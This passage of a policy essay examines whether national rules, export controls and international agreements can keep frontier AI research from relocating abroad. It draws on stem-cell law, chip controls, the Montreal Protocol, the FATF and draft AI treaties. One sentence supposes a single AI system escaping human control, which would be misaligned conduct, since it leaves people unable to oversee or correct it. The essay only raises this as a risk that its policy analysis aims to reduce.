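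The claim about concentration holds for chips and money but not for results. American organisations produced 53% of the notable models in 2025, the same as the American share of papers in the broad count of gain-of-function research. Only perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide did the riskiest pathogen experiments, which is about the number of leading AI companies.

For now, the futility argument is much stronger for abilities that AI has had for several years than for the newest ones. A single country's rule against training a 2024-level model would be close to unenforceable, because so many groups elsewhere could train one. A rule against training the most advanced models would be much harder to escape by moving, and its main drawback for the United States would be losing ground to existing Chinese companies. How much those companies could gain would depend largely on chips, and Epoch AI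 expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

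## Can one country's rules follow its researchers abroad?

A government that restricts research at home can also try to restrict it abroad, using extraterritorial rules that bind its citizens, money, goods or technology outside its borders. Moving a project abroad does not free it from such a rule. But officials can rarely arrest people or seize equipment in another country without its government's help, so they have to rely on what researchers still need from the country that made the rule, such as a passport, a grant, chips or access to customers.

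### Rules on people

Germany banned the making of embryonic stem cell lines in 1991, but the law did not mention imported lines. After the researcher Oliver Brüstle applied in 2000 for a grant to work on imported cells, parliament passed the Stem Cell Act, which took effect in July 2002. Scientists needed official approval to import or use the cells, and could get it only for lines derived before 1 January 2002, according to *The German Stem Cell Act* by the law professor Jochen Taupitz. Parliament chose a date already past so that German demand could not cause anyone to destroy embryos abroad. Importing or using cells without approval carried up to three years in prison.

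The act did not make clear whether "use" meant only use in Germany. Under general German criminal law, someone who commits an offence jointly with a person abroad is liable for their own part in it. A scientist in Bonn who shared a project with a colleague in Britain might therefore commit a crime when the colleague used a newer cell line, even though British law allowed it. Professors ran an extra risk because German law can treat them as public officials, and it covers more of what officials do abroad. *The Scientist* reported that a legal opinion commissioned by the German Research Foundation advised them to be careful even when working in another country.

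Taupitz describes a great deal of fear but no prosecutions. According to *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany*, a page from DRZE, a German ethics reference centre, German researchers were hardly ever able to join international projects that used newer lines, and few could get European Union money for stem cell research. In 2006 the research foundation said it knew of scientists who had avoided or left the field and who blamed its poor prospects and bad reputation in Germany, so the legal risk of working with foreigners was only part of the problem. The older cell lines were also of poor quality, which would have put off foreign partners regardless of the criminal law.

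On 11 April 2008 parliament voted by 346 to 228 to move the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and to limit the act to cells located "in Germany". Scientists could now work with a foreign partner who used newer lines, as long as the cells stayed abroad. But under the 1991 law, it was still a crime for someone in Germany to help make a new line abroad. Stafford had earlier suggested in *Stem cell collaboration illegal* that German scientists who wanted to make new lines might have to leave the country to do so legally.

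Taupitz makes two objections to the original act that also apply to other research. The first is that states disagree about what protection embryos deserve, so Germany had a weaker claim to protect those abroad than those at home. This objection is weaker for a dangerous virus or AI system, which could harm Germans wherever someone built it. The second is that German demand was too small to affect how many embryos foreign laboratories destroyed. This objection is harder to answer for AI, because a country that binds only its own researchers may lose their contribution without stopping the work.

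In October 2022, the United States restricted its people more directly through new export controls on Chinese chipmaking. "US persons" needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China. The term covers citizens, green card holders and foreigners living in the United States, according to Semiconductor Digest. Many people claimed that every American in Chinese chipmaking had to resign, but The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022) corrected this, as the rule applied only above set technical levels, such as memory chips with 128 layers or more.

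Companies reacted within days. The government announced the controls on 7 October, and the rule on US persons took effect on 12 October. That day the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its staff in the United States to stop all dealings with Chinese customers (Fortune, 2022). By 13 October the Chinese equipment maker Naura was reportedly telling its American employees to stop research work. Reports emerged on 23 October that the memory chip maker YMTC had asked Americans in core posts to resign and that several had already left (Jeong, in *US Export Controls Leave No Choice*). Evertiq reported that the American suppliers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had withdrawn their American workers from China.

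Nobody seems to have counted the departures. Semiconductor Digest carried a market research firm's description of "mass withdrawals" from four Chinese chip sites, but according to reports about YMTC, it was unclear how many people would leave. The speed of the departures is easier to establish, and it makes sense because resigning takes a day, while setting up a laboratory in another country takes months or years. The rule was also unusually well aimed. Cao reports in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several executives at the targeted firms had worked in the American chip industry and become US citizens before returning to China.

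A similar rule for AI would stop an American researcher from avoiding a domestic ban by taking a job in London. It would have less effect on the many foreigners in American labs. A Canadian engineer without a green card, for example, would stop being a US person after moving home. An American could give up citizenship, though few would do that for a research project. A lab abroad could also avoid hiring Americans.

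Of the tools discussed here, a rule on people depends least on how much computing power a project needs. That is an advantage for AI projects that need little, but the rule would be harder to enforce on them because officials might never hear of five people training a model on rented chips. In 2022 the employers were large companies whose staff were easy to identify, and some told Americans to stop work before any official intervened.

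A rule for AI would also be hard to draft. A vague ban on helping with dangerous AI abroad could scare researchers away from harmless joint projects, including safety research, as the German act did with stem cells. The chip rule limited this problem by setting technical thresholds. The nearest equivalent for AI is a threshold for the amount of computing used in training, but a high threshold would not cover AI trained with modest amounts of computing.

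### Conditions on money

A funder can attach conditions that apply wherever the work is done. NIH's condition on the EcoHealth grant bound the laboratory in Wuhan, and NIH's 2014 pause held up Ron Fouchier's experiments in the Netherlands. The funder enforces these conditions by withholding money, so it needs no powers in the other country. Researchers can avoid the conditions by finding another funder, unless the penalty extends to their other grants, as it does under the 2026 American policy on pathogen research.

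Grant terms would have little effect on today's leading AI companies, which are funded by private investment and sales. The terms would matter more if capable AI became cheap enough for universities to train, since most research universities depend too heavily on public money to ignore its terms.

Governments can also limit private investment abroad. Under a US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025, Americans may not invest in certain Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. For AI, the ban generally covers systems trained using more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological. Investors must report deals involving systems above 10²³ operations. The rule applies to American investors even when they act from another country, and the Treasury can fine violators up to twice the value of a deal.

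The rule cuts off American money and the advice that often comes with it, but only for companies tied to China. Americans could still pay for restricted research in Britain or the United Arab Emirates. The rule may encourage some companies to move, because a start-up that cuts its ties to China can become easier for Americans to back. Manus's move to Singapore may be an example, though American pressure on Chinese companies went well beyond this rule.

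If limits on American investment abroad covered every country, they would be a more serious obstacle to a lab leaving the United States. Training a leading model costs so much that few groups could do it without American investors, though a much smaller project might find a non-American backer.

### Control of chips and models

The United States can control chips that never enter the country. Under its foreign direct product rules, a product made abroad can fall under American export law because its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC, for example, uses American machines to make AI chips in Taiwan. If a Chinese company orders a covered chip, TSMC needs an American licence to supply it, even if no part of the chip was made in the United States. A separate test covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts.

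The October 2022 controls added and revised rules of this kind, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Another firm, Covington (2022), described them as expanding American jurisdiction over items manufactured elsewhere. The rules can work without inspectors entering a Taiwanese factory, because a chipmaker that ignored them could lose access to American equipment, which would hurt it far more than losing one customer.

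By late 2026 it was unclear how firmly the government would use this power. The Trump administration had recently allowed sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to let Congress review such licences. In early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips being diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had not known about it.

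Chip controls could make it very hard for a leading lab to rebuild its training cluster in a country the United States had cut off. But the controls mainly target China and other rivals. To stop AI research from moving to Britain or the Emirates, the government would have to refuse chips to friendly countries or attach conditions to their use. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have capped chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

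New export rules also don't affect chips that are already abroad. Most places have too few to run a leading lab, but many have plenty for a training run that needs only a few thousand. So chip controls, though among the strongest tools against frontier research, are among the weakest against AI that needs only modest compute.

These controls also give other countries a reason to do without American technology. European firms tried this with "ITAR-free" satellites, but doing so was harder than their marketing had suggested. Replacing American chipmaking tools is harder still, but China has been working on it for years. Each additional use of the controls makes replacing American technology more worthwhile, which is an argument for saving them for the most dangerous research.

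Other governments can copy the method. In October 2025 China announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. It suspended the rule for a year the following month, as part of a trade truce. Governments can also order companies to disobey another country's rules. Since 1996 the European Union has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, so a company subject to both laws may face a penalty whichever it follows. An AI rule that the host country had approved would be less likely to cause this kind of conflict.

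In 2026 the US government extended export controls from chips to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, even an Anthropic employee, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law lets the department impose such a requirement by notifying a single company, without first writing a general rule.

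Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all its customers, including Americans, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It received approval for a broad launch in early July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order to Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer.

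Moving abroad would not have helped Anthropic escape this order. A lab that moved would probably employ more foreigners, and a licence would have to cover each of them. The order would be less effective against a group that trained its own model abroad or built on one that anyone can download. The order's legal basis is also open to challenge. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is legally unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply.

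### Rules on products sold in a large market

A state can also regulate what people sell to its residents, wherever the seller is based, so a company can't avoid the rules by moving abroad if it keeps selling to those residents. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the best-known version the "Brussels effect". A company that sells in the European Union has to follow EU rules for those sales, and may then follow the same rules everywhere because making two versions costs more. Other governments sometimes copy the rules too.

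The effect depends on whether a company can treat one market separately. Meta and Apple held back AI features in Europe alone, so neither delay shows European rules spreading to the rest of the world. Anthropic had no quick way to separate its users, so its response to the June 2026 order about foreigners cut off Americans as well, although that order was an export control rather than a condition of sale.

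The EU's AI Act is a better test of the idea. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, including companies based elsewhere. Several leading American developers signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, while Meta refused. Safety testing is difficult to confine to Europe because companies usually sell the same model everywhere. But many of the signatories already had safety policies, so their signatures are only modest evidence that Europe changed their behavior.

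Rules on products don't automatically cover research. The AI Act's duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the act excludes research, testing and development before that point. It also excludes models built solely for scientific research. A lab in California could train a powerful model, study it and use it to speed up its own work without offering it in Europe. If the main danger comes from how a company uses a model internally, rules that take effect when the model goes on the market apply too late.

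Market rules have the most influence on companies that depend on revenue, as nearly all the leading developers currently do. These rules would have little influence on the university laboratories and secretive groups that could enter the field if training became cheap.

### How far the American bills would reach

Three proposals to regulate advanced AI were pending in the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each regulates a different activity, which largely determines how well it could deal with work abroad.

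| Proposal | What it mainly regulates | Work abroad it could probably reach |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above a computing limit | Foreign training by companies that operate in the United States |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Foreign models offered to Americans |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Development, internal use and release | Foreign work by companies with a substantial American presence |

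(The last column is an inference from published summaries and, for the FRONTIER Act, from the July 2026 version.)

The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers "any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026). This definition does not mention where the training takes place, so it is not obvious that an American company could escape the rules by renting servers in Malaysia, and a foreign developer with American customers might be covered too. The bill would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, as well as its release, in an emergency (BillTrack50).

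American courts might read the definition more narrowly. They presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce did not overcome this presumption. A company directing a foreign training run from San Francisco would probably still be acting partly in the United States. A subsidiary in London that did everything there would have a better argument that the law does not apply to it. Trahan has since revised the bill, but if the final text keeps this wording, Congress would need to state plainly that it covers training abroad.

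The computing limit creates a larger gap. A training run at the limit of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, assuming they ran at 40% of their top speed. If the computing needed for the same ability keeps halving every eight months, about 1,300 of those chips could train an equally capable model in the same time three years later. That run would use about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a twentieth of the limit, so the bill would not cover the model, whether someone trained it in Texas or in Singapore.

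Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, much like a condition of sale. A developer that moved to Canada would presumably still need approval to serve American customers, but could do research there without releasing anything in the United States.

The draft SAFE AI Act would regulate research most directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improved or the inputs used to develop them. These powers would cover the internal use that product rules miss, at least at companies the government could supervise.

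American officials could not require a lab in Abu Dhabi to let them work on site if it had no business in the United States. They would have more influence over a company with headquarters, customers or data centres in the United States, because it would have something to lose. The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions civil penalties and emergency powers, but not work abroad. Hashim and colleagues also don't mention a rule in any of the three bills that would bind individual American researchers, as the 2022 chip rule did.

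Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. A large lab would struggle to move its computing abroad in that time, but Manus changed countries within months. If Congress wanted to cover small companies that leave, it would have to decide how far the rules apply abroad before the 18 months began.

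## What kind of international agreement would keep AI research from relocating?

A country has little power over a foreign laboratory that needs none of its people, money, chips or customers, but it can ask the host country to restrict that laboratory. An international agreement arranges this in advance. Each member restricts the work on its own territory, so researchers gain nothing by moving from one member to another. This requires harmonization, in which states agree to apply the same or equivalent rules, but only on a few points.

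### Which rules have to match

Members can adopt identical rules, as European Union countries do with EU regulations, which apply word for word in all of them. They can also agree on a minimum standard and let any member be stricter. In 2021, more than 130 governments endorsed a 15% minimum tax on large companies, and each may still charge more. Under mutual recognition, members keep their own procedures but accept each other's decisions. American and European regulators accept each other's inspections of many medicine factories, so those factories avoid a second inspection.

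Under mutual recognition without a minimum standard, developers would seek AI safety approval wherever it was easiest to get, because every other member would have to accept it. Identical rules would prevent this, but they are slow to negotiate and amend, a serious drawback when a computing threshold can go out of date in three years.

A minimum standard on a few points is probably enough, because small differences don't make people move. The invented start-up would lose nine months of output by relocating, so it would not move to avoid paperwork that took up one month a year for three years. In the four historical cases, the differences that mattered were whether the work was legal, whether anyone would pay for it, and how long permission took. For AI, members would therefore need to agree on which research to ban or license, including research a company uses only internally, and on roughly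 how long a licence should take. They would also have to enforce the rules, since a country that doesn't enforce its ban attracts the same people as a country without one. They could keep different rules on privacy, copyright and chatbots for children, because a company can't avoid rules on what customers receive by moving its laboratory.

### How much a coalition can cut

Suppose the members of an agreement hold a share *s* of the world's capacity for some kind of research and cut their restricted work by a fraction *c*. A fraction *d* of the lost work reappears outside the agreement. This is the displacement rate again, with the members in place of a single home country. The world total then falls by:

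s · c · (1 − d)

In the table below, which uses invented numbers, members always cut their work by half.

| Case | Members' share (s) | Displacement (d) | Members give up | Outsiders add | World total falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 25% | 40 | 10 | 30% |
| Displacement rises | 80% | 75% | 40 | 30 | 10% |
| Large hold-out joins, same displacement rate | 95% | 25% | 47.5 | 11.9 | 35.6% |
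| Large hold-out joins, outsiders can grow only by half | 95% | about 5% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 45% |

(The "give up" and "add" columns are percentages of the original world total.)

A hold-out state is one that stays outside the agreement and could host the restricted work. If a hold-out with 15% of world capacity joins and the displacement rate stays the same, the reduction grows only from 30% to 35.6%. But the displacement rate would probably fall, because the remaining outsiders have just 5% of world capacity and would have to more than triple it to take on that much work. In the starting case, outsiders had to grow by only half, from 20 to 30. If the remaining outsiders can also grow by at most half, the reduction is 45%, and most of the improvement comes from lower displacement.

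How fast outsiders can grow depends on what the research needs. They can't grow much if it needs scarce equipment that members control. But if it needs a few thousand ordinary chips, outsiders could easily grow to the level in the second row, where members give up just as much for a third of the benefit.

The formula gives all research equal weight. If the fear is a single AI system that escapes human control, one successful project outside the agreement could be enough to produce it, and less research worldwide would mainly delay it.

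### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its drafters worried that factories would move to countries that hadn't joined. Members therefore had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in 1989, and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country could avoid these limits by joining or by showing that it met the treaty's requirements.

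Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer members paid for much of their conversion. South Korea, which had been expanding its own CFC production, is the usual example of a country that joined because of the trade limits. China and India joined after the fund was agreed. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty, and members have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

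The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade limits made staying out more expensive for each country as others joined. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the money, and CFCs were an easy case in other ways, because fairly few companies made them and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

The treaty also had enforcement problems. Smugglers sold CFCs in rich countries through the 1990s. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later Rigby and colleagues traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists detected this violation by measuring CFC-11 in the air, but AI research leaves no comparable physical trace to measure.

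Members had also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. They gave up in 1993 because customs officers had no practical way to identify such goods. Trade limits on AI would constantly face the same problem, since software written with the help of a banned model looks like any other software.

### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

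The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and publishes the names of countries that fall short. The standards are not a treaty. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF named 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative, most of them outside its membership, and by 2006 it had removed them all. It now keeps a "grey list" of countries that have promised reforms and a "black list", which for the past few years has consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. More than 80 jurisdictions have left the lists after making changes.

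Banks do much of the enforcement, because they treat customers from listed countries as riskier. In the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that a grey-listed country's capital inflows fall by 7.6% of its GDP on average. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime.

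Passing a law is easier than enforcing it, though. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, asking for an untraceable company. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for the identity documents that international standards require. Firms in small tax havens, which the lists had put under pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, which the FATF has never listed. The lists also hurt legitimate charities and small businesses in listed countries, because banks sometimes find it cheaper to drop them than to check them.

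The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) changed laws in dozens of countries that had no say in its standards, which makes it the more encouraging precedent for AI on coverage. It is the less encouraging one on results, because nobody has shown that it greatly reduced money laundering.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) combines these two approaches by proposing an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether a country had adopted adequate rules and was enforcing them, while the country's own regulator inspected its developers. The International Civil Aviation Organization already audits countries in this way, and a government can keep out airlines from countries whose supervision it considers inadequate.

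Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. If certification required both measures, a country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certificate.

A country would then have a reason to join even if it didn't share the others' worries about AI. The international auditors would also need less access to company secrets than inspectors of individual laboratories, so governments may find the scheme easier to accept.

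The plan's import ban depends on tracing AI through supply chains. The Montreal Protocol's members could not manage this even for a chemical. The ban would also have little effect on a project that sells nothing. The export limits on chips look more useful against relocation, because they restrict how far outsiders can expand. The plan covers civilian AI, as its title indicates, so a government could continue the same research in a military programme.

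### Draft treaties that would stop the research

Other proposals would restrict the research directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a computing threshold. Projects above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and management. Development would continue unless an international network of government AI safety institutes ordered a pause because the risks were unacceptable.

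The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published a stricter draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility open to inspection.

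At 40% of top speed, 16 of these chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster just under the limit could not easily produce a banned model. But if the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then three years later the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 80 days. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and work on more efficient training could do both.

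Members could act against a country that persisted with banned work, using force as a last resort. According to the draft, the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but better training methods could undermine it and the political will does not yet exist. Leading developers don't support a halt either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Anthropic could not carry out most of its business plan under such a treaty, but many people with no stake in the company share his worry about authoritarian states.

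### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests a way to define limits without counting chips. He argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. If it always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, and if it always gave it one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

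OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between an early chatbot and a system that can do original mathematics.

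Under Pachocki's plan, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind, and said OpenAI had put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing training and testing of its best models in September. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*,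 concluded that the proposal amounted to having no limits.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for good results. The Rupture Brief reports that in Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of ability, so a limit on loss would have treated them the same. Labs that reached the limit could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

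The labs' figures also can't be compared with each other, because each lab tests on its own code. An outside body could solve this by testing every lab's models on the same secret set of text. It would have to correct for differences in how models divide text into fragments, but that calculation is routine. No test this simple would capture the effect of reinforcement learning, so a workable limit would probably need several.

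Despite these problems, a limit on what a model can do has one advantage over a computing threshold: it still applies when training needs less computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at the evaluation group METR who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to computing power for this reason. The advantage holds only for models that somebody tests, and a group that trained in secret would not submit its model.

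A company that had signed such an agreement would gain nothing by moving, because its promise would apply wherever it worked. Companies that had not signed could continue as before. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed dealing with them in stages. First, each leading company would admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees, as some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because some coordination between competitors raises legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

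### Where official talks stand

Governments have agreed on much less. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Their statements matched closely, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

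On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would be used to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

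Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Disputes over chips remained unresolved after the meeting (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

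None of this limits research. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September doesn't limit it either, since it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The United Nations created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI in 2025, but they can only inform and advise governments. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which the United States signed under President Biden, is a binding treaty, but it largely exempts research on systems not yet in use.

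A country facing the Montreal Protocol's trade limits knew it could end them by joining the treaty. The United States, by contrast, has not told China what AI rules it would have to adopt to get better chips, so the American chip controls may slow Chinese research but give China no reason to sign an agreement. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking Chinese cooperation. That protects the American lead if talks fail, but it rules out offering China better chips, the most valuable thing the United States could offer.

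### Can members check research that needs few chips?

Members could check each other's largest projects fairly well, using satellite pictures, electricity records and chip sales. Inspectors could then examine what the chips were doing. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) collects methods of this kind, including some that need no cooperation from the other side.

These methods work less well for smaller projects. Inspectors could not search every building that might hold a few hundred chips, and nobody keeps a full register of the millions of chips already in use. Research on better training methods may need only small experiments, so a member could let it continue without much risk of being caught.

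The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development of biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. If a programme of that size could stay largely hidden for over a decade, so could a small AI laboratory.

Supporters of a treaty reply that secrecy hinders research. A hidden group can't recruit openly, publish, buy many chips or learn from outside critics, and any member of staff might report it. Scher and colleagues rely on legal bans and several overlapping ways of checking research, so that a cheat would have to get past all of them. This is a reasonable case for expecting secret research to progress more slowly, but it is weaker when a government protects its own secret project, as the Soviet government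 did, because a scientist who reported it would be defying the state.

### Weak rules, uniform rules and protected leaders

States may agree only on rules that require them to change little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that countries keep most of their treaty promises because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. The US–China talks fit this description so far, since an incident channel is useful but doesn't require either country to give up any research.

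An agreement can start with modest limits and tighten them later, as the Montreal Protocol did. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996, because they had learned that the ozone layer was in worse condition and substitutes were more promising than they had thought. Governments might also tighten an AI agreement after a serious accident, but nobody has a substitute to offer a country that wants the most capable AI.

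A second worry is that countries that share a rule also share its mistakes. When Britain licensed mitochondrial replacement and the United States blocked it, doctors everywhere learned from the British births. They would have learned much less if both countries had adopted the American position. Minimum standards reduce this problem, because members can still try different methods above the minimum. Variety is also less valuable where one country's experiment could injure people in another. A country that allows a risky fertility treatment mainly endangers its own patients, but a dangerous AI system could harm people in other countries too.

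Companies already in the lead might also use shared rules to stay there. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for slower progress. Karpf takes the concern about risk seriously but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's essay lends this suspicion some support because it presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

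Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on its form. Limiting every company to the same yearly improvement keeps them in their current order, while a ceiling on ability lets rivals catch up once the leaders reach it. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a ceiling, although labs could raise it by showing better safeguards, and the richest labs would probably manage that first. Audit costs would also burden small companies more, unless the rules applied only to the most capable models.

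Supporters answer that the leaders already have the advantage without an agreement, since almost nobody else can afford to compete. Supporters could make their case more convincing by putting an independent body in charge of the limits and giving countries that accept them access to the benefits of advanced AI. The Montreal Protocol's fund did something similar for countries that gave up cheap refrigerants.

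### Which countries would have to join

The smallest useful agreement today would include the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that China has received only about a tenth of the computing power added since 2022, so its membership would barely change *s* in the formula. It would matter more for *c*, because the United States is unlikely to accept deep cuts while Chinese companies carry on, and for *d*, because those companies are best placed to take over the work.

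Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would come next. They host a modest share of leading AI research but supply much of what it needs, including nearly all the advanced chips, the machines that print them and the memory used with them. If they refused to supply countries outside the agreement, little research would relocate, even if there were many such countries. Members would also want commitments from countries that rent out large data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and from Britain and France, which have strong AI laboratories. That makes about ten countries, few enough to negotiate together.

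If the AI research needed only modest compute, many more countries would have to join the agreement, including India, Germany, Canada, Israel, Singapore and probably dozens of others. Most countries with a good university could host the work using chips they already have.

An agreement would then have to be nearly universal, as the Montreal Protocol became over two decades, and would need a way to press the last few hold-outs to join. Lists like the FATF's might work on states that depend on foreign banks and investors, but they have not made North Korea comply. The ten or so countries that matter now could make the later task easier by registering chips as they are sold and deciding early which efficiency research to keep unpublished. Both steps become less useful each year as chips and methods spread.
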